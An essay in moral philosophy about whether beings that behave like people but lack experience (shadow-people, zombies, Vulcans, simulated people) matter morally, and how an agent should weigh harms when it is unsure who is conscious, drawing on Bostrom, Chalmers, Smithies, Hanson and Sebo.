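# Moral concern among simulated and unconscious people: thought experiments about agents whose real patients are distant or hidden

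## What do these thought experiments describe?

Philosophers who want to know what makes a being matter morally sometimes imagine an agent surrounded by figures that look and act like people but have no experiences, or that the agent believes have none. The beings the agent can really harm may be, for example, in a distant country, outside the simulation that contains the figures, or hidden among the figures where nobody can identify them. These cases separate human behaviour from human experience. In ordinary life the two occur together, so it is hard to say which one we are responding to when we refrain from hurting someone.

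*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) is mostly about "ancestor-simulations", computer re-creations of the entire mental history of humankind in which everybody is conscious. But Bostrom also considers simulations that include only a small group or a single individual in full. Everyone else would be a zombie or "shadow-person", simulated in just enough detail that the conscious inhabitants notice nothing suspicious. He calls a simulation with only one conscious mind a "me-simulation". If you lived in one, you might have breakfast with your family, argue with a colleague and step over a man asleep in a doorway, and you would be the only one of these people who experiences anything.

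One of Bostrom's two caveats is that it is not obvious that anything could behave just like a real human and still lack conscious experience. Descartes raised an older version of this doubt. He thought that any machine built to pass for a human could be detected because it could not use language creatively or act appropriately in arbitrarily varied situations. The doubt applies less to a shadow-person than to a perfect duplicate, because a shadow-person only has to convince observers for as long as they are looking. A face glimpsed from a train would need almost no inner workings to do this, while a spouse of thirty years would need far more.

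The other caveat is numerical. Bostrom holds that if a fraction x of all observers like you are in some situation, and nothing in your experience tells you whether you are one of them, then your credence (the probability you give the claim) that you are in it should be x. An ancestor-simulation holds roughly 100 billion people and a me-simulation holds one. So if there are A simulations of the full kind and M of the lonely kind, the fraction of their inhabitants who live alone among shadow-people is

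M / (M + 100 billion × A)

and this passes one half only when there are more than 100 billion me-simulations for every ancestor-simulation. Unless you think they outnumber full simulations on that scale, you should not expect to be in one.

The figure is a head count and doesn't predict how many simulations of either kind anyone would run. It may also be easier to reach than it looks. Bostrom thinks simulating brains takes most of the computing power, so if shadow-people needed almost none, the computing power for one ancestor-simulation could run something like 100 billion lone minds. He says it is unclear how much less they would need. The harder it is to fake a person convincingly, the fewer lone minds the same machine can run, so the second caveat depends partly on the first. The shadow-people scenario is in any case a poor guess about our own circumstances, but it can still be useful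 in ethics, since we can ask what someone in that position should do without thinking that anybody is in it.

### Agents, patients and zombies

A moral agent is a being that others can hold to moral standards for what it does, such as an ordinary adult. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally because it matters "in its own right, for its own sake", a phrase that *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) borrows from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent.

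Moral status is the property of mattering in that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if its suffering is at least somewhat bad for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on others, and if someone who harms it without justification wrongs the animal. A car has no moral status, so your reason not to scratch your neighbour's car is for your neighbour's sake. Similarly, an argument that we should treat a being well because cruelty to it would make us crueller to others may be sound even if the being has no moral status. Many philosophers also think that moral status comes in degrees, so that an ordinary human has full moral status and a rabbit has less.

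Consciousness is subjective experience. Thomas Nagel (1974) wrote that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a brick. Affective consciousness is the part of experience that feels good or bad, such as a toothache or the relief when it stops. One can imagine a creature that has every other kind of experience but lacks affective consciousness. David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), calls it a philosophical Vulcan, after Mr. Spock. It sees, thinks and pursues goals, but has never enjoyed or suffered anything. Shadow-people, by contrast, have no experience of any kind.

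This makes them similar to the philosophical zombie, a being as like a human as possible but without consciousness. Definitions differ on how alike the two must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Zombies* uses a strict definition, exactly like us in all physical respects, because philosophers mainly use zombies to argue that physical facts cannot account for consciousness. When the topic is ethics, Chalmers is less strict and invites readers to picture a silicon version of a human if they find that easier. The difference matters because many philosophers deny that a strict zombie is possible, yet plenty of them accept that something could match our behaviour, or even our functional organisation, and have no experience. They can therefore still take the shadow-person seriously.

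An apparent person is anything that looks and acts like a person to the agent, such as a lifelike robot, whether or not it has an inner life. A simulated person is an apparent person produced by a computation, such as any inhabitant of Bostrom's ancestor-simulations. The definition leaves open whether simulated people are conscious.

### From "simulated" to "does not matter"

Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how human beings react to torture. It creates simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and subjects them to simulated torture. A natural reaction, he says, is that the project is horrific if they suffer and perhaps acceptable if they are unconscious. We can't determine whether they are conscious just from knowing that they are simulated.

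Someone who defends the agency on the ground that "it's only a simulation" is therefore relying on a longer argument:

1. These figures are simulated.
2. Simulated figures are not conscious.
3. What is not conscious does not matter for its own sake.
4. So these figures do not matter for their own sake.

Philosophers dispute both of the middle premises. The second conflicts with substrate-independence, the view that a mind need not be made of any particular material, so a computer running a suitable program could have experiences. Bostrom assumes this view, though he grants that it is somewhat controversial. He needs only a modest version, on which copying a brain's computational processes in fine detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would be enough for experience. He does not claim that human-like behaviour would be enough, so shadow-people remain possible in his scheme.

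In an interview with Nautilus, *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers argues that simulated people could be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Consciousness seems unlikely to fade along the way or vanish at one particular chip, so it most plausibly survives throughout, and a simulated brain could have it too. Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms. In a later reply to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that some of the reasons for thinking otherwise, probably the main ones, are not good. If his doubt is correct, people who are only software lack our kind of experience, and the one conscious person in Bostrom's selective simulation would have to be a biological being connected from outside.

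Chalmers accepts the third premise, but *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent philosophers who leave room for moral status without consciousness. One of them, Ladak, concludes that AI systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing even if they are not conscious. This position is less common. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats agency as a possible basis for moral patienthood but acknowledges that many philosophers still think consciousness is necessary.

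### What the agent believes and what is true

An agent can be wrong about whether the figures in front of it feel anything, and it can be wrong in either direction.

| | The figure feels | The figure does not feel |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent believes that it feels** | A parent comforts a child with a broken arm. | A police officer smashes a car window to save a baby, which is a doll. |
| **The agent believes that it does not feel** | A visitor discusses the funeral at the bedside of a patient who can hear. | A first-aid trainee practises on a plastic manikin. |

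The doll case is real and happened in Keene, New Hampshire, in July 2016. As CBS News reported in *Doll Mistaken For Baby In Hot Car Prompts Police Rescue*, several callers had told police about an infant in a parked car. An officer broke the window and began CPR on what turned out to be a detailed silicone replica of an infant. "It looked like a baby," he said afterwards, according to TIME. He did roughly what the trainee does, to roughly the same sort of object, but unlike the trainee, he believed he was treating a baby.

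The opposite error is more worrying, and there is evidence from hospitals that it happens. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 241 brain-injured patients who showed no observable response to spoken commands. The researchers recorded the patients' brain activity while giving them instructions such as "imagine playing tennis", and 60 of them (25%) responded. That figure needs some care, because it comes from a convenience sample at specialised centres, and about half of the 60 already had a diagnosis that allows for signs of awareness, such as following an object with the eyes. Going by the published percentages, the rate was still roughly one in five among patients whom examiners had classed as unconscious.

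Newborn babies are a more familiar but less clear-cut example. Well into the 1980s, many clinicians performed invasive procedures on them without adequate pain relief. According to *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain*, health professionals of that decade believed that newborns did not feel pain as children and adults do. Dominsky and Solt (2026), in *Fetal Pain*, report that the clinicians cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that the babies were insensitive. To the extent that the second account is right, some of those doctors belong in the top row of the grid, because they thought the baby might well feel pain but judged the drugs more dangerous. A clearer example comes from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, whose young hero destroys a real species in what he thinks is a training exercise.

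Belief also comes in degrees, which a grid with two rows cannot show. An agent who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the figures feel fits neither row, and much of the difficulty in these cases comes from such agents.

### Where the real patients are

Even if the figures in front of an agent are not conscious, the agent's actions may still affect someone who is. The thought experiments, and the real cases like them, differ in where these moral patients are.

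- They may be far away, in the same world as the agent but out of sight. Imagine that all your neighbours are shadow-people and that the money you spend impressing them could feed someone overseas who really is hungry.
- They may be outside the simulation. Bostrom suggests that the people running a simulation could watch everything in it and might reward or punish the inhabitants. That gives the inhabitants a selfish reason to behave. For the simulators to be patients in the story, something done inside must be able to help or hurt them, as it might if they rely on the results.
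- They may be behind the figures. Chalmers distinguishes "pure sims", who exist entirely within the simulation, from "bio-sims", who have a real body outside it, like Neo in *The Matrix*. The figure you meet is software, but there is somebody on the other end. Anyone who has insulted a cartoon character in an online game has been in a mild version of this situation.
- They may be among the figures. In a selective simulation with a small conscious group, nothing on the surface marks out its members. The hospital wards are similar, and the brain tests don't fully solve the problem. Of 112 patients who visibly did respond to commands, Bodien and colleagues got a response on the brain tests from only 43, so a patient who fails the test may well be aware.
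- Or the only patient may be the agent itself, as in a me-simulation. Cruelty there would have no victim except, possibly, the person who commits it.

An agent often cannot tell which of these arrangements it is in, and they call for different behaviour. Ignoring the figures harms nobody in a me-simulation, but it could be disastrous if there are people behind them.

These cases let us consider separately three questions that ordinary life runs together. The first is whose interests count. Chalmers's zombie trolley problem raises this question, since the driver of the runaway trolley must kill either one conscious human or five zombies and knows all the facts. The second, harder question is what an agent should do when it has only its beliefs to go on. The economist Robin Hanson gives the unsettling advice that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things equal, care less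 about others. The third is what conduct shows about the agent. The officer in Keene who broke a window to rescue a doll he took for a baby helped no one, but you would think better of him for it. You would think a good deal worse of him if he had believed it was a baby and walked on, even though he would have harmed no one.

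## Do beings that behave like people but feel nothing count morally?

Chalmers designed his zombie trolley problem to find out whether a being with no experiences can matter for its own sake. In the basic version, the driver must choose between killing one conscious human and killing five zombies. Chalmers writes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that many people would save the human, though not everyone agrees. He asks us to ignore any good the zombies might do for others, since a zombie surgeon could be worth saving for her patients' sake.

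### One zombie, five zombies and a planet of zombies

Chalmers varies the numbers. To see what each verdict implies, suppose that a human life counts for 1, a zombie's for z and a chicken's for c, and that we can add these values together.

- With one zombie on one track and one human on the other, saving the human implies that z is less than 1, so consciousness counts for something. If you see nothing to choose between them, you are treating z as equal to 1, and consciousness adds nothing to the features the two have in common.
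- With five zombies against one human, saving the human implies that 5z is less than 1, so z is below a fifth. A zombie then falls short of full moral status, which requires mattering as much as an ordinary human. It could still have partial status, at a tenth of a human, say.
- The extreme case is a whole planet of humanoid zombies against one conscious chicken. If there are N zombies, saving the chicken implies that N × z is less than c. With eight billion zombies, and a chicken that counts for a thousandth of a human, z is below one eight-trillionth. Anyone who would save the chicken therefore seems to think that zombies have no moral status at all, while anyone who would save the planet thinks they have at least a little.

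Adding up moral claims is a simplification. If you think no number of small claims can outweigh one large claim, you could save one human rather than any number of zombies and still give each zombie some moral status.

Chalmers has a strong judgment that you should save one human over one zombie, and a weaker but still reasonably strong one that you should save the human over five. His intuitions are quite unclear when the choice is between a chicken and a planet of zombies. He is somewhat inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but says that in practice he would kill the chicken, partly because with so many zombies at stake, even a small chance that they matter is worth taking seriously. He also thinks zombies could arguably have intelligence, rationality and agency, which might give them some moral status even without consciousness. On one common view in environmental ethics, a tree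 matters a little in its own right, and if a tree does, then presumably a zombie does too.

So the cases are better evidence that consciousness matters a great deal than that nothing else matters. Chalmers accepts this. He thinks it would not be unreasonable to believe that a being without consciousness could have partial, or perhaps even full, moral status.

### Vulcans and the kinds of sentientism

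Zombies lack every kind of experience, so we can't use them to work out which kind matters morally. Chalmers instead uses philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious but never enjoy or suffer anything. This case distinguishes two forms of sentientism. According to consciousness sentientism, a capacity for any kind of experience is necessary and sufficient for moral status. Affective sentientism requires a capacity for affective consciousness in particular. Both views deny moral status to zombies, but only affective sentientism denies it to Vulcans. Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?", belongs to the affective tradition, as does Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*.

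Suppose five Vulcans are on one track and an ordinary human is on the other, or that you could save an hour's drive by killing a Vulcan. Chalmers thinks you should not kill the five Vulcans to save the human, and that killing one to shorten your journey would be monstrous. In his view, a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's and in much the same way. He allows that, with one of each on the tracks, the human's prospects of joy or misery might decide which one to save, but killing either would be far more serious than killing a chicken.

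One might object that Vulcans are impossible because every experience is at least faintly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that if feelings can be positive or negative, it is hard to deny a neutral point between them. One might also object that nobody could pursue a goal without feeling anything about it. In response, he cites neuroscientists who distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other.

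He admits that his judgment about Vulcans is something of a brute intuition. To turn it into an argument, he considers people with a very narrow range of feeling. Some real people partly fit this description. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who does not feel physical pain, also has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, although she has plenty of positive experiences. If a person's pleasures and pains were all extremely faint, how much would that person matter?

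If a being with only faint feelings matters about as much as anyone else, affective sentientists must explain why the tiny step from faint feeling to none removes all its moral status. If it matters only a fraction as much, then real people with muted emotions presumably matter less than excitable ones, a conclusion Chalmers finds obviously false and monstrous.

I think affective sentientists should choose the first answer. A small difference in amount can also be a difference in kind. For example, a patient with a very faint pulse is alive, but a patient with none may not be. Perhaps someone who cares faintly about what happens to her has something at stake, while a Vulcan has nothing at stake. But this reply works only if feeling is what gives a being a stake in its life, and that claim needs a separate argument.

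### Smithies's reply

Declan Smithies tries to supply that argument in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He agrees with Chalmers that zombies have no moral status, but thinks that whatever excludes them also excludes Vulcans.

Smithies begins by questioning the trolley cases. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten your commute, yet neither has moral status. They have only what he calls derived moral significance, meaning that they matter because of what they do for beings who matter for their own sake. Vulcans might matter only in this way too. This is a good reply to the case of the hour's drive, which shows only that a Vulcan's life outweighs a small convenience. It is less convincing about the five Vulcans, because few people would let a human die to save five paintings. Chalmers adds that even if we stipulate that the Vulcan's death affects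 nobody else, he still finds it about as bad as a human's.

In his main argument, which doesn't rely on trolleys, Smithies asks why zombies lack moral status. He and Chalmers both link moral status to welfare, so the question becomes why nothing can be good or bad for a zombie. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank, is a reason to doubt the simple answer that only experiences can be good or bad for anyone. Someone who has real friends seems better off than someone in the machine who has the same experiences but no friends. If friendship and achievement can be good for us beyond how they feel, we need to know why a zombie can't have them.

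Smithies's own answer has three steps:

1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give reasons only by disposing the being to feel pleasure in what it desires.
3. So nothing can go well or badly for a being that cannot feel pleasure or displeasure.

The first step is a version of Peter Railton's resonance constraint, which holds that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. To illustrate it, Smithies describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has sensations and simple thoughts, such as "That is red", but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Moving red objects closer or taking them away neither helps nor harms it. Chalmers discusses an even simpler blob that has only occasional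 experiences of brightness. Both blobs are conscious, but Smithies thinks it very implausible that either has any welfare.

For the second step, Smithies borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man, usually known as Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. Radioman doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from switching the radios on. Smithies argues that this disposition explains what Radioman does without giving him any reason to do it, so it is not a real desire. Zombies and Vulcans are in the same position with respect to all their goals. A Vulcan, unlike Radioman, might judge its goals to be valuable, but Smithies replies that such a judgment can justify an action only if something else justifies the judgment, and he thinks this must ultimately be a feeling.

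### Chalmers's answers and a middle position

Chalmers thinks that even Radioman has some reason to turn on radios, though not a very good one. More importantly, he denies that Vulcans resemble Radioman. A Vulcan scientist runs an experiment because she believes it will advance science and that science is important. Asking what justifies that belief can lead to a regress, but he points out that the same is true of our beliefs about mathematics, and we don't conclude that mathematics rests on pleasure.

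This second step looks like the weakest part of Smithies's argument. People keep tedious promises to the dead without expecting to enjoy it, and it seems odd to say they have no reason to unless the thought of keeping the promise pleases them. Smithies could answer that they would feel bad about breaking it, but it isn't obvious that the bad feeling is what makes the promise worth keeping.

Chalmers is less sure about the blobs. He is somewhat inclined to give even the brightness blob partial moral status, and he doubts the resonance constraint, but he is open to being wrong. He is more confident that a creature counts if it can consciously think. He finds it at least somewhat attractive to hold that consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for partial moral status, and conscious thought for full status. To explain why zombies are excluded, he suggests that things can be meaningful,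 and so valuable, only to a conscious being, though he calls this speculative. Smithies, replying to an earlier version of this explanation in *Reality+*, objects that it assumes what it was supposed to explain.

Luke Roelofs has proposed a compromise called motivational sentientism. As Chalmers describes it, a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, which can include value judgments as well as feelings. On this view, Vulcans count, but zombies and wholly indifferent blobs do not. Chalmers considers this much more tenable than affective sentientism but still too narrow. He imagines a pure thinker who has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics but no feelings, senses or motivation to act, and he thinks killing it would be very seriously wrong.

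Joshua Shepherd, whom Chalmers cites, questions the compromise that moral status requires consciousness but not feeling. He asks why, if a Vulcan matters because it pursues things it judges valuable, those judgments must be conscious. A zombie version of the Vulcan could pursue the same goals, and it would not be mistaken about its feelings, since it would not claim to have any. The best answer Shepherd finds is that consciousness puts us in direct contact with valuable things. But knowledge also puts us in contact with them, and a zombie could arguably know that a friend is loyal or that a theory is beautiful. He concludes that each of three views is reasonable: that moral status requires feeling, that it requires only some form of consciousness, and that it requires neither.

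The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) offers a different compromise by separating moral status from how well a life is going. A Vulcan's welfare stays at zero because nothing in its life feels good or bad. If we could give it feelings, we would have reason to do so for its own sake, because the same individual would then enjoy them. Giving experiences to a zombie would be more like creating somebody new.

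### Desires and agency without consciousness

Other philosophers accept that zombies can count morally. Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist who is about to dissect a small robot while its mother, also a robot, begs for its life. Neither is sentient. Kagan has no doubt that the dissection would be wrong, because the robots are agents with plans and ambitions for their own lives. Uriah Kriegel disagrees. He thinks the story uses words like "desperately" that imply the robots have feelings after all, and that you can't harm a collection of metal plates by opening it up.

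Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, reach a conclusion similar to Kagan's by combining a popular theory of desire with a popular theory of welfare. On the first, you desire something if you are disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. On the second, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you desire. Neither theory includes consciousness as a condition. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants use a language model to plan their days. One inhabitant, whose written description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went around inviting the others and asking what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this character wanted the party to happen, and that getting the party could be good for the character whether or not the character had any experiences.

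They also imagine a zombie with many satisfied desires and real achievements, then give it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. If its successes did it no good before, it is hard to see how seeing white could make them good for it. They think the same is true if the zombie gets a constant, mild feeling of pleasure instead.

The example is effective against the idea that any experience, however slight, is enough to give a being welfare. It is less effective against Smithies, who requires a being to take pleasure in the particular things it desires, or against Chalmers's suggestion that conscious thought confers full moral status. Smithies would also deny that the zombie has desires to satisfy. Much of this dispute is therefore about what a desire is, and Smithies's account, which makes pleasure part of desire, is a minority view.

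Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments have implications even harder to accept than the ones they object to, and that we should keep treating sentience as a requirement. Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism & Sentientism*, asks whether excluding zombies is a prejudice, like ignoring animals because they are not human. He points out that some non-humans clearly have interests, while no non-conscious entity clearly does. This gives us a reason to treat the two exclusions differently, though it doesn't prove that zombies have no interests.

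A being might also have moral status without welfare. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can be enough, so a self-governing agent could have a claim on us even if nothing were good or bad for it. He adds that on some plausible views autonomy requires consciousness. If one of those views is right, his argument applies to Vulcans but not zombies. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues instead that things can matter positively or negatively to a being that is not sentient.

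### What if zombies are impossible?

All these arguments depend on our reactions to imaginary beings, some of which may be impossible. If physical facts settle every fact about consciousness, an exact physical copy of a human could no more lack experiences than an exact copy of a lake could lack water. The trolley problem is still useful, because Chalmers does not insist on exact physical copies. But the more the zombie differs from us, the less certain we can be that its lack of consciousness explains our verdict. For example, someone might save the human because the zombie looks like a machine.

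Illusionists have a more serious problem with the method. They believe that phenomenal consciousness, the "something it is like" that zombies are supposed to lack, only seems to exist. If they are right, we lack it too, and a rule that denies moral status to zombies also denies it to us. In *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer concludes that ethics should not be based on phenomenal consciousness. He thinks this holds even for materialists who believe that consciousness is real, because they should accept that it is a physical process very different from how it seems.

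Kammerer's first argument concerns creatures unlike us. Suppose we knew everything about the physical process that constitutes human experience, and found that octopuses have a process that only partly resembles it. There might then be no further fact about whether octopuses are conscious, and we would have to decide how to use the word. Kammerer thinks a creature's moral status can't depend on a decision like that. His second argument is that we feel certain that pain is bad because we seem to see its badness directly when we attend to our own pain. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about pain's value. Introspection might be wrong about the nature of pain and still right that it is bad, but Kammerer says that anyone who makes this reply must now give us a reason to believe it.

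Kammerer suggests looking at what creatures want instead of whether they are sentient. On his view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes very intensely, and we can investigate desires by studying behaviour and function. Desires range from the crude preferences that some researchers attribute even to bacteria up to human caring, so he doesn't expect them to provide a sharp new boundary, though he thinks the more sophisticated kinds matter more. Leonard Dung has since defended sentientism against these arguments, and Kammerer maintains in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024) that the threat remains. He accepts that philosophers who reject materialism about the mind, such as Chalmers, can avoid both arguments.

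### Could a simulated brain be conscious?

For anyone who thinks consciousness matters morally, the status of simulated people depends on whether they are conscious. Chalmers bases his case that they could be on the gradual-replacement argument, in which silicon chips replace your neurons one at a time. The rest of your brain receives the same signals as before, so your behavior doesn't change, and you can still say that you are enjoying a sunset after every neuron has been replaced.

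Suppose the silicon brain has no experiences. Then your experiences must have stopped at some point during the replacement. If they stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron among billions ended them all while changing nothing else about how your brain worked. If they faded gradually, then halfway through you saw a dull sunset while sincerely reporting a brilliant one. You would have been reasoning perfectly well but badly wrong about your own current experience. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that your experience would most likely survive.

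We can turn a silicon brain into a simulated one by replacing its many chips with a single computer that calculates what all of them would have done. If that doesn't affect consciousness either, we can give the simulated brain a simulated body and surroundings, and the result is a conscious simulated person.

Critics can challenge the replacement story at several steps. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as are patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Their brains are damaged, though, whereas in the story everything works as it did before. A better objection is that no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Neurons also affect one another through diffusing chemicals and electrical fields, and a part that reproduced all of this might have to be very like a living cell. Anyone who shares Godfrey-Smith's doubts about non-biological minds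 can raise this objection. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, conflicts instead with the last step, because it implies that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a brain.

The argument gives good reason to think that being made of silicon does not by itself rule out experience, but the move to software is less secure. It also doesn't show whether figures that only behave like people have experience. It applies to a system that copies the workings of a brain part by part, as the people in Bostrom's ancestor-simulations do, while a shadow person can produce the same smile with much less computation.

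If moral status depends on having desires, some shadow people may have it and others may not. A passer-by whom the program creates for two seconds has no lasting goals. A convincing spouse of thirty years would have to remember plans, react to setbacks and pursue projects consistently, and might then count as having desires even without consciousness. Unlike ethical behaviourism, desire-based views do not treat human-like behaviour as sufficient for moral status.

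The table shows which beings have at least some moral status on each view, assuming that the conscious simulated person has feelings and goals like ours and that the zombie functions as much like a human as a being without consciousness can.

| View | Zombie | Vulcan | Conscious simulated person | Shadow person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective sentientism | No | No | Yes | No |
| Motivational sentientism | No | Yes, if conscious judgments of value can motivate it | Yes | No |
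| Consciousness sentientism | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Desires are enough | Yes, unless desire requires feeling | Yes, unless desire requires feeling | Yes | Only if it has goals of its own and desire does not require feeling |
| Either welfare or autonomy is enough | Yes, if autonomy is possible without consciousness | Yes, if it is autonomous | Yes | Only if it is autonomous, and autonomy is possible without consciousness |

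## How much should an agent care about people who are probably not real?

Someone who might be living among Bostrom's shadow people has only a credence about which of the figures around them have experiences, so deciding which view of moral status is right isn't enough to work out how to treat them. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argues that even a small credence gives such a person reason to live differently, including by caring less about others.

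### Hanson's party

Hanson begins with the standard principle that when you don't know which of several possible worlds you live in, you should weight the effects your action would have in each world by how likely you think that world is. You carry an umbrella on a 30% chance of rain because getting soaked is much worse than carrying a little extra weight. The possibility that you are simulated should affect your decisions in the same way, if some consequence you care about would be different in a simulation.

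Hanson estimates what would be different by looking at the simulations people make now. He suspects that most simulations of history would be for entertainment. He also expects designers to save computing power on whatever hardly affects the result, as engineers do when they simulate a vibrating aircraft wing in more detail where it bends most.

His main example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for someone in the future who wants to attend it. The simulation will last one night and contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the visitor leaves to wander the city, the program might erase everyone at the party and replace them with people on the street. A simulated guest who knew this and wanted to live as long as possible would keep the visitor amused and discourage anyone from leaving. She would have little reason to save for retirement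 or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation will end before she retires and does not include Ethiopia.

Nobody knows anything so specific about her own situation. But Hanson thinks we can act on whatever the possible simulations have in common, and one likely common feature is a cheap background. A designer could generate the behaviour of distant people from statistics, replay recordings of earlier simulated people, or run very simple programs that mumble "peas and carrots" like extras in a film. His argument about other people then goes as follows:

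1. You should weigh the worlds you might be in by your credence in each.
2. You have some credence that you are in a simulation whose designers saved computing power.
3. In such a simulation, many of the people far from the action would be fakes.
4. You care less about fakes than about real people.
5. So, all else equal, you should care less about how your actions affect the rest of the world.

Hanson's conclusion is weaker moral advice than it sounds. He uses "should" to mean only what would satisfy ordinary human preferences, such as the wish to live longer, avoid pain, have influence, and have other people live longer and avoid pain too. He makes no claim about what we owe anyone. He also assumes, without argument, that you care less about fake people. Most of us probably do, but someone who thinks desires are enough for moral status might make an exception for the more elaborate fakes.

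Hanson doesn't say how much less to care. Suppose you have credence s that you are in such a simulation, that a fraction f of the people you affect in one would be fakes, and that fakes count for nothing. Other people should then matter to you, on average, 1 − s × f times as much as before. If f is nine tenths, their weight falls to 0.7 when s is one third, but only to 0.9991 when s is one in a thousand.

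Some philosophers think s should be very low. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that simulation scenarios are sceptical scenarios, which deserve a low probability before we look at any evidence. He compares them to worlds exactly like ours until today in which everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. Those worlds fit all our observations, but we shouldn't take them seriously. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would run simulations on the necessary scale for science or recreation. Keeping biological people in them would be expensive, so most of the people in large simulations would have to be software. If his doubts about conscious software are justified, your own experience is evidence that you are not software, and Hanson's argument is much weaker. You might still be a visitor from outside who has forgotten arriving, in which case most of the other guests would be fake.

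The discount is also uneven, because the figures that take little computation to simulate in Hanson's argument are the ones far from the people of interest. His argument therefore gives you more reason to neglect strangers abroad than the woman standing next to you. The discount matters mainly when you weigh other people against yourself. If it applies equally to everyone two charities could help, it doesn't affect which charity is better.

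### Weighing a harm that may have no victim

*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo 2018) compares three principles for dealing with beings that might be sentient. The incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient, and the precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. The expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one.

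When the question is whether to harm a figure, the expected value principle gives a simple test. Let p be your credence that the figure can be harmed, H how bad the harm would be if it can, and B the benefit of going ahead. Harming the figure passes the test only if

B > p × H

Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the man in front of you feels anything, and that a good laugh is worth 1. If an insult would do 5 units of harm to a real person, its expected harm is 0.05, so the laugh outweighs it. If breaking his arm would do 10,000 units of harm to a real person, the expected harm is 100, which far outweighs the laugh. The laugh outweighs the insult if your credence that he feels anything is below one in five, but it outweighs the broken arm only if your credence is below one in 10,000. Saying that a figure is "probably not real" is therefore not enough to defend an act,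 because the defense also depends on how much the act would harm the figure if it were real.

A harm can pass the test and still be wrong. If you can get the laugh without insulting anybody, there is no reason to accept even a small expected harm. Some moral views also forbid certain harms even when the benefits are greater. If the benefit goes to someone else who may not be real, you have to discount it too. For example, you might push one passer-by over to save another from a bus. If they are equally likely to be real, p cancels out, so you should do whatever you would do if both were certainly real.

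Doctors face the same calculation with patients who don't respond. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) discusses Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors kept her intubated without sedation for months because they wrongly assumed she was not conscious. The case comes from Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, which recommends erring on the side of caution. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this case doesn't require a special rule of caution. Even a small chance that she was conscious, multiplied by how much she would then suffer, seems to outweigh any downside of sedating her.

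A strictly precautionary rule requires more than this. If there is a 1% chance of 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 5, so accepting a loss of 10 to prevent it is not worthwhile by the expected value principle. A strictly precautionary rule might require you to accept the loss anyway. That may be attractive when the possible harm is grave, and Alexander Guerrero has defended a principle of caution about killing in particular.

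Birch argues for caution because we tend to do terrible harm to sentient beings when we deny that they are sentient, while treating non-sentient beings as sentient is often a less serious mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the second mistake can be serious too. If a runaway trolley will destroy either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one. A doctor would face the same problem with one dose of medicine and two patients, one of whom might be a shadow person.

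### One doubt about a thousand zombies

Chalmers cites moral uncertainty to explain why he would kill a chicken rather than a planet of zombies. In his view, you could reasonably rescue a thousand zombies and let one chicken die if you thought there was just one chance in a thousand that a zombie counts for as much as a conscious chicken. By the expected value principle, those two options are exactly tied, because each zombie has an expected value of a thousandth of a chicken. The principle would favor saving the zombies if there were at least 1,001 of them, and a planet of eight billion would have an expected value of eight million chickens.

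The thousand zombies are alike in every relevant way, so either all of them matter or none do. Adding more zombies increases the number who would matter if any do, but the probability that any of them matters stays at one in a thousand.

A crowd of shadow people may contain real ones even if each figure is probably not real. Suppose each of a thousand figures has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious people is one, and the chance that there is at least one is about 63%. In a crowd of eight billion with the same odds, millions are almost certainly conscious.

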